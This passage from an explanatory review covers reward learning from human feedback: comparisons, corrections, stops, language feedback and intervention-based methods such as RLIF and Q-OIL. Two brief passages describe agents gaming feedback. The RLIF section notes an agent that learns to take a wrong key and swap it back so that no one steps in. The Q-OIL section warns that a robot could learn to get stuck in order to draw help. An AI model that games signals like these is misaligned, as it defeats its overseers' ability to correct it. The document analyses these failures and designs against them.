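A mark and a correction can each supply information the other lacks. With only the correction around the rug, the robot's belief is 27 per cent each for the child and the vase. If the owner also marks moment 2, its belief in the vase drops below 5 per cent and its belief in the rug rises to 61 per cent.

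### What else could the owner have done?

The robot sees the same route from the same owner in the second and third rows of the table. It draws a conclusion four times as strong from the demonstration only because its designer assumed the owner chose from four routes instead of two.

The exponential rule shows where the difference comes from. The new route carries a penalty of 0 if the rug matters and 2 if the child matters, which alone favours "rug" by e², or 7.39, to 1. The robot must also account for the other routes the owner could have chosen. With two routes, an owner who minds the child has no good option, so choosing a bad one is weak evidence of what they mind. With four routes, that owner could have kept away from the child and didn't. Even if the owner is perfectly rational, the two-route correction can't favour "rug" by more than 2 to 1, whereas the evidence from the demonstration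 and the comparison grows without limit as β rises.

Researchers disagree on the choice set for a correction. Larian and colleagues compare the corrected run only with the robot's own run, a kind of feedback that Jeon and colleagues call an "improvement". Jeon and colleagues treat a correction as one push chosen from all the pushes the person could have given at that moment. Metz and colleagues (2025) let the person change the robot's run into any other trajectory. Under this last definition, the same correction would give the robot 7.39-to-1 evidence if the four routes were the only trajectories. Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer can get an unstated choice set wrong. For example, the designer's choice set would be wrong if a sofa blocked the way around the child.

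A choice between options that all share a feature reveals nothing about whether the person wants that feature. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a goal on a small grid with a rug on the way. Comparing two routes shows that the rug is bad but gives no information about the goal, because both routes end there. A correction doesn't either, because it bends the path without moving its end point. A demonstration is evidence about the goal, because the person could have gone somewhere else.

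The size of a demonstration's choice set is also a practical problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out that the set may be infinite, which makes the sum in the choice rule hard to compute. One solution is to treat a demonstration as a series of smaller choices, one action at a time, and score each action by its Q-value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) do this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, also because nobody can choose a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next.

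### How far each signal narrows the possibilities

The robot can keep a list of three explanations, but it has to track a region when the reward has continuous weights on several features. Larian and colleagues assume a perfectly rational teacher, so each choice gives an inequality on the weights, like those from the coffee robot's corrections. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the region of rewards still possible, and its volume measures how much ambiguity is left. With two features, the region is a wedge of a disc.

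The first test used five randomly chosen queries for each kind of feedback in one small grid world. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible goals, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. Demonstrations have an advantage here because each one yields many inequalities, while a query of any other kind yields one. In every situation along a demonstration, the action taken must be at least as good as each action not taken.

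Averaged over 100 random samples, the order stayed the same for every number of queries tested, from 1 to 20, but the gaps changed. A single demonstration cut the region to a narrow wedge, and further ones changed it little. Comparisons left a wide wedge at first but came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and stops levelled off with much more ambiguity left, because new queries kept cutting the region in similar directions.

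With unlimited feedback, the order is different. Comparisons narrow down the goal the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. However many demonstrations a person gives, they only show that the best runs beat the rest, so they may not show which of two poor runs is worse. Corrections can rank two poor runs, but only if both start from the same situation, whereas comparisons can rank any two runs.

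Larian and colleagues prove that comparisons leave less ambiguity than each of the other three kinds if the environment contains at least one ranking that the other kind does not already imply. The order of the other three comes from computing the regions for one grid, not from a proof.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies unlimited data without assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features. It too finds that demonstrations by a perfect expert are more ambiguous than almost any other source. This ambiguity often does no harm, because most of the remaining possible rewards lead to the same best behaviour in the environment where the robot learned them.

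Skalse and colleagues also find that comparing fragments of runs can reveal more than comparing complete runs. Suppose one reward function penalizes the coffee robot only for passing the child. Another does the same, but also adds 5 when the robot reaches the doorway and subtracts 5 when it leaves. Every complete run through the doorway has the same total under both (leaving aside the discount on later rewards), so people would need to compare a fragment that ends in the doorway to distinguish the two functions. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of fragments remove this kind of ambiguity, if people choose by the exponential rule and can compare any fragments, down to single steps.

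Marking the best or worst stretch of a run is also a choice between fragments. It gives information about where in the run the reward lies, which is one advantage over comparing whole runs, but the fragments all come from the same run.

The same proofs imply that a person who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. If an owner prefers the route around the rug every time, the robot learns that the rug is bad but not how bad. If the owner prefers it 88 per cent of the time and β is 1, the robot can infer a penalty of 2. This depends heavily on people making mistakes exactly as the exponential rule describes, and on the robot seeing the same comparison many times, so it would be unwise to count on it with real people.

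In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) used simulated feedback to train a neural network to estimate the reward in each situation and how uncertain that estimate was. In grid worlds, demonstrations left little uncertainty along the expert's path and a lot everywhere else. Comparisons covered more of the grid but sometimes led the network to assign high reward to squares that many runs merely passed through. Ratings of whole runs revealed the goal but gave little information about the squares around it, and stops revealed dangerous areas but gave little guidance on where to go instead. A network trained on all four kinds was best or nearly best in four of six environments, but it had more feedback in total than the networks trained on one kind. When the total was held fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind in the continuous-control tasks, but in the grid worlds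 a single informative kind often beat the same amount of feedback split among several.

### Why a stop is confined to one path

An emergency stop is a comparison between a run and the same run cut short. The two are identical up to the stop, so they differ only in whether the robot stays where it stopped or does everything it would have done next. Every feature in that difference comes from the run itself.

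Suppose the owner stops the coffee robot in the kitchen doorway, where standing still carries no penalty. The robot learns that the rest of the trip, counting the rug, the child, the vase and the delivery together, is worth no more than standing still. It learns nothing about the hallway carpet, because the run didn't go there. A comparison with a run through the hallway could teach it about the carpet.

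The same reasoning applies to credit assignment, though Larian and colleagues did not study marks. Two stretches of one run can differ only in features that appear in that run, so a person who can only mark moments cannot express a view of the hallway until the robot goes down it.

Being confined to one path is sometimes an advantage. In one set of experiments, Larian and colleagues used a grid world with a penalty of 8 for touching lava, 2 for being next to it, and 1 for each unit of distance from the goal. When they picked feedback at random, the agent learned better from stops than from comparisons. The stops clustered just before the agent stepped into lava, which was the most important thing to learn about. Comparisons could in principle have revealed more, but two randomly chosen runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

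### Unlimited feedback in one house

Larian and colleagues also prove a limit that comes from the environment and applies to every kind of feedback they study. Each pair of runs in an environment has a difference in features. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, then some wrong reward function fits all the feedback anyone could give in the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second.

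The proof relies on a change to the weights that no run in the first environment can reveal. For example, in a house where the child always sleeps on the rug, every route either meets both or avoids both. The true weights in this example are 0 for the rug and −2 for the child. Lowering the rug's weight by 2 and raising the child's by 2 leaves every run with the same total reward, so no demonstration, comparison, correction or stop in that house can rule out weights that make the robot avoid rugs and ignore children. A shift of 3 would also fit all the feedback from that house, but it would reward the robot for passing close to the child.

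The theorem does not establish how common such environments are. To get some idea, Larian and colleagues generated 200 tiny grids with two kinds of cell and computed which rewards would remain possible in each after every demonstration a perfect expert could give. Some layouts narrowed the possible rewards to a thin wedge, and others left a large region. In their main example, two grids have the same reward and the same two kinds of cell in different arrangements. A reward learned in one is sure to work in both, which may not be true of a reward learned in the other.

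A reward can depend on where an action leads as well as on the action itself. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a robot learns such a reward from demonstrations, the learned reward can take essentially any value in a new environment for actions whose results have different probabilities there. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most kinds of feedback leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

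Larian and colleagues tested an algorithm for choosing those environments. It lists every inequality that feedback could produce across a set of training layouts, then repeatedly picks the layout that adds the most new inequalities. It picks individual pieces of feedback within those layouts in the same way. The researchers used 50 layouts of a plain grid and 50 of the lava grid, kept a fifth of each aside for testing, and repeated everything ten times. They measured regret, the reward an agent loses by following the learned reward function instead of the true one.

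For every kind of feedback, regret on the unseen layouts was zero in the plain grid and near zero in the lava grid. The same amount of feedback picked at random left clear regret in both grids. Demonstrations needed the fewest layouts, an average of 4.3 in the plain grid and 5.5 in the lava grid. Stops needed 12 in the lava grid, compared with about 7 for corrections and comparisons. In a detailed map of 50 lava layouts, stops were also the only kind to leave any regret, 0.188 on average.

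These results show what feedback could achieve under very favourable conditions. The reward is a weighted sum of features that the agent already knows. The teacher never makes a mistake, knows the true reward, and understands how every training layout works. The unseen layouts come from the same generator as the training ones. By contrast, a coffee robot's owner has only one house and no list of inequalities, and might never think of moving the rug.

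### Choosing the next question

A robot that can ask for feedback can help choose which kind it receives. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it ask for the feedback with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in its uncertainty across the answers the person might give. Information gain is measured in bits. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if the robot considers both answers equally likely beforehand.

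For the coffee robot, with the same costs and β as before, the gains are:

| Question to the owner | Bits expected at the start | Bits expected after a mark on moment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which moment was the worst? | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Which is better: around the rug and past the child, or over the rug and away from the child? | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Please demonstrate one of the four routes | 0.22 | 0.24 |

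Asking for a mark is slightly better at first, because the answer can show whether the owner minds the vase or one of the other two, the rug and the child. Once the owner has marked moment 2, a second mark adds little even if the owner judges the run afresh, so the robot should ask for the comparison. The demonstration offers more options than the comparison but is less useful in both columns. An owner who minds the rug and an owner who minds the child are both likely to show the route that avoids both, so the robot can't tell which one the owner minds.

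In other settings, it is best to start with demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person teaching a robot which colours of square to prefer. They used eight grid worlds, four for teaching and four for testing. In each of ten rounds, the robot asked for a demonstration or a comparison, choosing whichever it expected to leave the smallest set of possible rewards, a simpler measure than information gain. Demonstrations were the better query early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone, and reached that level in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

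*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that if a robot collects demonstrations first and then picks its comparisons by information gain, it learns at least as much as it would in the reverse order. The order matters because the robot can adapt its comparisons to what the demonstrations left unclear. Picking by information gain also keeps the robot from asking pointless questions, such as comparing a run with itself, which has a gain of zero.

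The simulated person in Jeon and colleagues' experiment never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues varied β, using the same value for both kinds of feedback, and found that demonstrations gave the most information when the person was highly rational, but comparisons gave more when the person was erratic. A person choosing almost at random from a huge set of trajectories will usually demonstrate one that reveals little about the goal. With a comparison, the robot can leave out uninformative options, as it does when it asks the coffee owner to choose between the rug and the child.

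So a robot needs a reasonable estimate of β to choose which kind of feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who taught a reward by giving demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and by answering easy comparisons. The robot learned better when it estimated β separately for each kind of feedback than when it set β to 1 for both, and the benefit was particularly large when it chose which kind to use. The study shows that the best kind of feedback to request can change with β, but it was too small, and its demonstrations too deliberately hard, to show how often this happens in practice.

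*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses the problem that people teaching a task with several requirements tend to neglect some of them. A robot that trusts their demonstrations equally on every feature therefore starts its comparisons with false beliefs. In one test case, a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. If the demonstrator took care over the laptop but not the person, a robot using the paper's method keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the person, and assumes that a nearby apple is irrelevant. It then chooses questions by information gain, so it asks about pairs of runs that differ in their distance from the person.

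In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour over the standard method by 13 per cent on average after five comparisons, and by 30.8 per cent in the best case. Merker and colleagues then had twelve people teach the coffee task. Choosing questions this way helped, and so did telling people which feature the robot was unsure about. In that study, the robot was given the feature that the demonstrations had neglected, so it could not misidentify it.

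In longer simulations where only one feature was unclear, telling people what to focus on eventually hurt performance, which rose over the first few questions and then declined. The simulated person judged only the distance from the human, so the answers contained no information about how to weigh that distance against the distance from the laptop. One participant in the study had the same difficulty and was not sure "how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

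## How many attempts does each kind of feedback save?

The coffee robot needs only a few questions because it starts with three possible explanations of what its owner minds. An agent that has to get a long sequence of steps right may start with many thousands of possible answers, and it will fail many times if feedback narrows them down slowly. In *Provably Learning from Language Feedback*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) developed a way to compare kinds of feedback by the number of attempts a learner needs. The machine-learning conference ICML published a revised version in 2026 as *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*.

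### Ruling out hypotheses

In this framework, a learner makes an attempt, receives feedback in words, and tries again. Each attempt has a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never sees the reward. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not making the best attempt every time.

The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. Each is a text that describes the task fully enough to determine what reward and feedback every attempt would receive. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might be that the user enjoys fantasy films from this century. The learner can work out which attempts would earn reward if a hypothesis were true, but it doesn't have to predict the wording of the feedback.

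It also has a verifier, which gives a hypothesis a penalty between 0 and 1 for conflicting with the feedback. Suppose a critic complains that a story summary overlooks the main character's motivation. The verifier penalizes any hypothesis under which a good summary can leave out motivation, but not those under which it must be covered. The learner drops hypotheses as their penalties accumulate.

How fast this works depends on how well feedback on past attempts predicts the reward of new ones. Xu and colleagues measure this with the transfer eluder dimension, the length of the longest run of attempts that can each still surprise the learner. Formally, let r(a, h) be the reward of attempt a if hypothesis h is true, and let ℓ(a, o, h) be the penalty for h after feedback o on that attempt. Attempt a can no longer surprise the learner after attempts a₁ to aₙ if every pair of hypotheses h and h′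 with

Σ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, o, h)] − ℓmin(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also has |r(a, h) − r(a, h′)| ≤ ε. The average E is over the feedback that h′ would produce, ℓmin is the lowest average penalty any hypothesis could get from that feedback, and ε is a small tolerance. In other words, if two hypotheses fit the same feedback so far, they must also agree about the reward of the next attempt. With random text as feedback, the dimension is infinite.

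Xu and colleagues prove that, by this measure, feedback in words is never harder to learn from than the reward itself if the verifier can distinguish any two hypotheses that disagree about an attempt's reward. A neutral mark can fail this condition because a person might tap a step whether it was right or wrong.

### A lock with five dials

The paper's main example is a hidden solution with L steps and S candidates for each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With 10 candidates and 5 steps, this is like a lock with five dials of ten digits. Suppose the lock opens at 3-8-1-4-7 and the learner tries 3-8-6-0-2.

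| Feedback | Combinations left after this attempt | Order of the dimension | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Most failures before the lock opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 99,999 | S^L | 100,000 | 99,999 |
| The first error is on dial 3 | 900 | S × L | 50 | 45 |
| Dial 3 should be 1 | 100 | L | 5 | 5 |
| The combination is 3-8-1-4-7 | 1 | constant | 1 | 1 |

A learner that is told only "wrong" can rule out one combination. It can't tell whether it had four digits right or none, so it has no better idea which of the remaining combinations to try next.

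The position of the first error is a signed mark with an exact meaning. It shows that the digits on dials 1 and 2 are right and that 6 is wrong on dial 3, so the learner keeps 3-8 and tries another digit on dial 3. Each failure rules out one wrong digit on one dial. With nine wrong digits on each of five dials, the learner can fail at most 45 times. The formal proof counts slightly differently, grouping attempts by the dial with the first error. Two surprising attempts in the same group can't share the digit on that dial, because the learner would already know that the digit fails there. That allows ten attempts in each of five groups, plus the right combination, for a total of 51.

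A correction gives the learner the right digit for a dial, so it doesn't have to search that dial and needs at most one correction per dial. Once it has the full combination, it doesn't need to search any further.

Pointing removes the exponential growth because the learner can solve the dials one at a time. A sixth dial would raise the number of attempts from 100,000 to a million if the feedback is only "wrong", but from 50 to 60 with marks and from 5 to 6 with corrections. With marks, the learner still has to search through the S digits on each dial. A correction removes that search, which saves only a further factor of S.

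The advantage of a correction over a mark therefore depends on how many alternatives each step has. If there are only two, as with the two keys on their hooks, the mark is enough to identify the right one. If each step of a written argument has 10,000 plausible versions, the learner may need about 50,000 attempts with marks but still only 5 with corrections.

The person's effort matters too. If the right digits are random, the learner needs 22.5 marks on average, or 4.5 corrections, so marking saves the person work only if a correction takes more than five times as long as a mark, including the time spent looking at each attempt. But a person who doesn't know the right digit can't give a correction.

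Marking every wrong dial saves more attempts than marking only the first. With every error marked, the learner can search all the dials at once, so it fails at most nine times, however many dials there are. By comparison, correcting only the first error could take 20 failures on a 20-dial lock. Xu and colleagues give the extreme case, a string of 0s and 1s, where marking every wrong position reveals the whole answer after one attempt. Marking every error relies on each step being right or wrong regardless of the others. In a proof or a robot's route, the steps after the first error may make sense only as a continuation of it, so there may be nothing useful to mark.

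The gap between judging whole answers and judging steps also appears in the theory of text generation. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) consider a language model that writes one piece at a time while a scorer rates the unfinished text. If the scores are perfect, generation time can grow roughly in proportion to the text's length, in cases where checking only finished texts would take time that at least doubles with each added piece.

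### Misplaced marks and wrong corrections

The guarantees of Xu and colleagues assume that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. If the correct setting on a dial is an eleventh digit the learner has not considered, marks will eventually rule out the other ten and leave the learner with nothing to try. In practice, a correction could supply the missing digit, but the theory covers only a fixed set of hypotheses.

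The learner must also be able to interpret the feedback, and the feedback must be unbiased, meaning that no false hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one. Occasional mistakes are acceptable if they average out, but consistently marking one step too late is not. If the true hypothesis's average penalty can exceed the minimum by up to Δ, the guarantee allows an extra loss of the order of √Δ on every attempt. For Δ = 0.01, that is about 0.1 per attempt, ignoring constants, and this allowance doesn't shrink with more attempts.

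Suppose dials 1 and 3 are both wrong, and the person marks dial 3. A learner that takes this to mean only "dial 3 is wrong" loses little, because it still rules out one wrong digit per failure and so fails at most 45 times. A learner that takes dial 3 to be the *first* error locks the wrong digit on dial 1 and discards the right combination. Once it has corrected the other dials, the person can only mark dial 1, which contradicts every combination the learner still considers possible.

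Marking a correct dial as wrong causes a different problem, because the learner crosses off a digit it needs. People can easily make this mistake when a fault becomes visible only later, as it did in many of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of checking reasoning step by step, calls rejecting a right step a completeness mistake. It calls accepting a wrong step a soundness mistake, which for the learner with the lock means that an error stays in place.

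Rohatgi and colleagues show how much a one-step delay in scoring can matter. In their example, a program writes a string of 0s and 1s and should choose 1s about 73 per cent of the time. If the scores arrive one step late, they don't depend on the digit the program is choosing, so it picks 1s only half the time, as it would with no scores. The late score can still show whether the previous digit was good. The paper's remedy is to let the program go back and erase earlier steps, which isn't possible for a learner whose steps are final.

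A wrong correction usually does more harm than a wrong mark. If the person wrongly marks the digit on dial 3, the learner loses one of ten candidates for that dial. If the person gives the wrong digit as a correction, the learner discards the other nine, including the right one, and then searches combinations that all fail.

One defence is to test a correction before relying on it, as the TRACE algorithm does in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026). When feedback appears to name a requirement, such as "from the 1990s", TRACE produces several answers that meet it and adopts the requirement only if no further feedback contradicts it. In a film-recommendation task, the researchers replaced half of the named requirements with false ones. TRACE succeeded in 60 per cent of 100 runs, while the best method that adopted requirements immediately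 succeeded in 8 per cent. Without the false requirements, the rates were 90 and 23 per cent, so false requirements explain only part of the gap. TRACE also depends on recognising contradictions reliably. In a version that uses only contradictions, success by a looser measure fell from 57 to 21 per cent when a language model, rather than a set of fixed rules, was used to detect them.

Li and colleagues also compared feedback that can name a requirement with feedback that can only contradict a guess. They used a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with three positions and 20 colours, which gives 60 possible requirements. TRACE tested about 18 of them on average when it could extract names from the feedback, and about 51 when it could not. With three colours, the averages were about 4 and 9. As with the dials, naming saves more tests when there are more alternatives, although each test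 here could take up to 15 guesses.

### HELiX in Battleship and Minesweeper

Xu and colleagues turned their theory into an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the feedback reasonably well. If one attempt is best under all of them, it makes that attempt. Otherwise, it acts on the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward, so that it either earns that reward or gets evidence against the hypothesis. The average regret per attempt shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4), where T is the number of attempts, so halving the upper bound on average regret takes 16 times as many attempts. This bound also grows with the square root of the transfer eluder dimension.

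In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 proposed three hypotheses with an attempt for each, then scored every attempt under every hypothesis. In Battleship, it had 20 turns to find and sink three hidden ships on each of 20 maps. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover all the safe squares. HELiX collected more reward in both games than the same model acting on one hypothesis at a time, but it used 4.02 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) in Battleship and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. The researchers checked ten Battleship runs by hand and found the true hypothesis among the candidates in about 96 per cent of steps.

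Every agent in a game received the same kind of feedback, so these results support the way HELiX explores but don't test the ranking of marks, corrections and solutions. The 2025 version of the paper includes a game closer to the lock, a modified Wordle in which the agent had ten attempts to guess a five-letter word and learned only which letter was the first wrong one. HELiX did better there too. Searching 26 letters in five places could take far more than ten attempts, so any agent that succeeds must rely heavily on knowing which strings of letters are words.

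### One answer or a rule

All four counts measure how quickly a learner finds one fixed answer. The full solution ranks first because the learner can copy it, but a learner that copies 3-8-1-4-7 doesn't learn why those digits are right. Given a new lock, it would again have 100,000 combinations to try. Adding an explanation to the solution would not improve its count.

Xu and colleagues point out a related gap in their measure, the transfer eluder dimension. If feedback always reveals a best attempt but the rewards can take any values, the learner only has to copy that attempt. Yet the dimension has no upper limit, because the learner still doesn't know what the other attempts are worth. It is 1 for the lock only because a single combination is right and all the others earn 0.

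The framework can also handle a different problem on each attempt if each hypothesis is a rule that connects problems to answers. The four counts then no longer apply, and the number of attempts depends on how well the feedback separates the rules. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies a learner that answers a new question in each round, where a question can have several acceptable answers. It compares three forms of feedback without assuming that any of the learner's rules is perfect. Depending on the feedback, the learner's regret stays constant, grows more slowly than the number of questions, or grows in proportion to it. With proportional growth, the learner's average performance never catches up with that of the best rule.

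An agent learning a rule can learn more from a mark than from a full solution. If the front-door key always hangs on the left in the demonstrations, the agent can't tell from them whether to choose a key by its label or its side. It can tell from a single thumbs-down for taking the left-hand key in a house where the keys are swapped.

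## When does the timing of an intervention teach more than the action taken?

When an owner takes over from the coffee robot mid-run, the timing is usually a negative mark, and it can teach something different from the correction that follows. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver's action learns to brake at the last moment, while one that learns from the timing can learn to avoid situations where the driver has to brake.

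### Copying what the person did

Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from a person's actions, trains a policy to predict what the person would do in each situation they demonstrated. Its errors compound, because one wrong action can take the agent into situations the person never demonstrated, where it is more likely to go wrong again. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) say that if the policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the person visits, and the loss at each step is at most 1, then in the worst case its total loss over T steps can exceed the person's by T²ε. With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the extra loss can reach 100, as bad as getting every step wrong.

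Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the missing situations. The agent runs its current policy, and the expert gives the right action for every situation the agent reaches. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy. The extra loss then grows only as uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the agent itself visits. The factor u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards (the action gap with an expert carrying on). If u is 1, the limit for the 100-step run falls from 100 to about 1. If a single mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

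DAgger is awkward for human experts, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger*. At every step, a weighted coin toss decides whether the agent or the expert controls the car, so the car responds to only some of the driver's steering. Drivers experience this as a lag and tend to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the agent drives until the driver judges the situation unsafe, and the driver then has full control until they hand it back. Only the driver's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

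Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road with parked cars. Each agent began with a policy cloned from 10,000 of a driver's actions and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger or cloning to avoid collisions and stay on the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent had control more of the time.

HG-DAgger uses the timing of a takeover to decide which actions to copy. It also records how uncertain the policy was at that moment, to estimate where the finished policy will be unsafe. But the policy never learns that it should avoid the situation that came before the takeover. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) that an agent trained this way can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still do arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them.

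### Learning from when the person stepped in

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) derives its reward only from the timing of interventions, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The action just before a person takes over gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to provoke as few takeovers as possible. The person may steer for a few steps after taking over, and those steps also go into the data, but the agent doesn't have to copy them.

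The agent can learn from the −1 even if it falls on a later step than the mistake. In the key-and-door run, the agent took the wrong key at step 3, but the person didn't stop it until step 12. RLIF would penalize step 11, where the agent was rattling the handle. But reinforcement learning passes a penalty back to the earlier actions that led to it. If runs with the right key end without a takeover, the agent can learn to prefer that key, though it has to try both to find out. It may also learn to take the shed key and then go back to swap it, which loses a point of real reward but provokes no takeover.

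In simulation, Luo and colleagues gave each expert separate levels of skill and judgement. The expert's actions came from a policy that could be very poor. When the agent's action was clearly worse than the expert's, according to a separate value function, the expert stepped in about 95 per cent of the time. The tasks were turning a pen with a robotic hand and making two simulated robots, Hopper and Walker, move forward. An expert at the 10% level scores a tenth as much as a reference expert.

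| Task and expert's skill | RLIF | RLIF with random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Pen, average of three experts | 78 | 35 | 54 | 41 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |
| Hopper, average of three experts | 109 | 91 | 49 | 43 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Walker, average of three experts | 104 | 67 | 37 | 30 |

With the weakest experts, both imitation methods did worse than behavioural cloning from the starting data alone, which scored 54 on the pen, 65 on Hopper and 44 on Walker. Copying bad corrections undid some of what the agents had learned. RLIF used the same experts and scored far higher.

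The random-timing column shows how much of this depended on when the takeovers happened. On the pen task, random timing cut RLIF's average from 78 to 35, below HG-DAgger's. On Hopper, RLIF still scored 91 with random timing, so much of its advantage there must have come from something else, possibly the starting data. Every method began with recorded runs by a good policy (50 for the pen and Hopper, 10 for Walker), so none of the agents learned from a weak expert alone. RLIF also counted every step in those runs as free of takeovers.

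Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real robot arm, with a human operator who took control by touching a 3D mouse. The arm learned from camera images, starting from five imperfect runs. One task was to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of training, or 20 minutes. The other was to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open, and the arm reached a 95 per cent success rate after seven rounds. Cloth is a good test for this kind of feedback because a reward function for unfolding it is very hard to write, but a person can easily see when the robot is getting it wrong.

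### Better judges than performers

Many people can tell that a driver is about to skid without being able to drive a rally car. Luo and colleagues prove that the limit on an agent's performance depends on the person's skill when the agent learns by imitation, but on the person's skill or judgement, whichever is better, when it learns by RLIF. Both limits also include an allowance that grows with the size of the mistakes the person lets pass and how far ahead the agent has to plan.

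The experiments support the part about judgement. For a Walker expert with 20% skill, the researchers varied the quality of the value function that decided when to step in. The agent scored 34 with a value function learned from a 10% policy, 67 with one from a 60% policy, and 103 with one from a 110% policy. Skill was a less reliable substitute for good judgement. With an expert of 110% skill and the worst judgement, the agent averaged 79, and its scores varied enormously between runs.

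The proof assumes that people step in because the agent's current action is worse than an alternative by more than some margin, and that they would never step in if the agent acted as they do. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with a clumsy person who has good judgement, who would presumably object to some of their own moves. Experiments are needed to test whether real people satisfy the first.

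### When real people step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot arm while it learned three manipulation tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task so they could estimate how good every action was.

People tended to step in after the robot's estimated chances of success had levelled off or fallen over several steps, even though its actions just before takeovers were about as good as at other times. In held-out data, a rule based on progress over the last nine steps identified 61 per cent of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on faulty actions like the one in RLIF. Neither rule was precise. Only 17.5 per cent of the progress rule's predicted interventions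 were correct, against 11.4 per cent for the faulty-action rule and 8.4 per cent for guessing. The briefing may also have encouraged the pattern, since the study describes participants as stepping in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow.

The corrections were also worse than demonstrations from the same kind of person. By the reference policy's estimates, the robot needed 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal after a correcting action as after the best one, compared with 1.91 times after a demonstrated action. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took control. Some corrections followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

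These findings point to a problem for imitation, because the agent copies slow actions and may mix incompatible plans. Other papers besides *Q-OIL* also find corrections uneven. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which applies HG-DAgger to many robots at once, filters out some of the actions around each switch of control, where operators hesitate or make abrupt adjustments.

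RLIF also has problems when people step in after a stall. The −1 goes to an action that may be no worse than the ones before it, and Luo and colleagues' guarantee no longer applies. Reinforcement learning can still trace the penalty back to where the stall began, but this takes more attempts. The robot may also stall at a place it has to pass through. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) builds on the observation that people take over when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and return control once it is through. A robot that gets −1 every time it hesitates at a peg hole may learn to avoid the hole. The 2020 method instead gives the human actions at bottlenecks extra weight in training, because the timing shows where the task is hard.

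People can also intervene late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) extends HG-DAgger to a person who reacts after a delay unless an error is critical. For an imitator, the delay changes which situations are paired with a human action. For RLIF, it moves the −1 reward to a later step.

### Corrections as hints for exploration

Q-OIL, the method Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, gives the robot a small bonus for every step a person takes during an intervention, on top of the reward for completing the task. The bonus makes the robot more likely to explore similar actions, but the task reward determines whether it keeps them. As the robot improves, people step in less, so the bonus has less influence.

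Rewarding interventions could teach the robot to get stuck so that someone will help it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the future reward from each situation, so a bonus for the intervention would also raise the value of the failing actions that led to it. Q-OIL uses two critics to prevent this. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first critic's estimate of later rewards, so the bonus raises the value of only the steps the person took. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as they increased the bonus.

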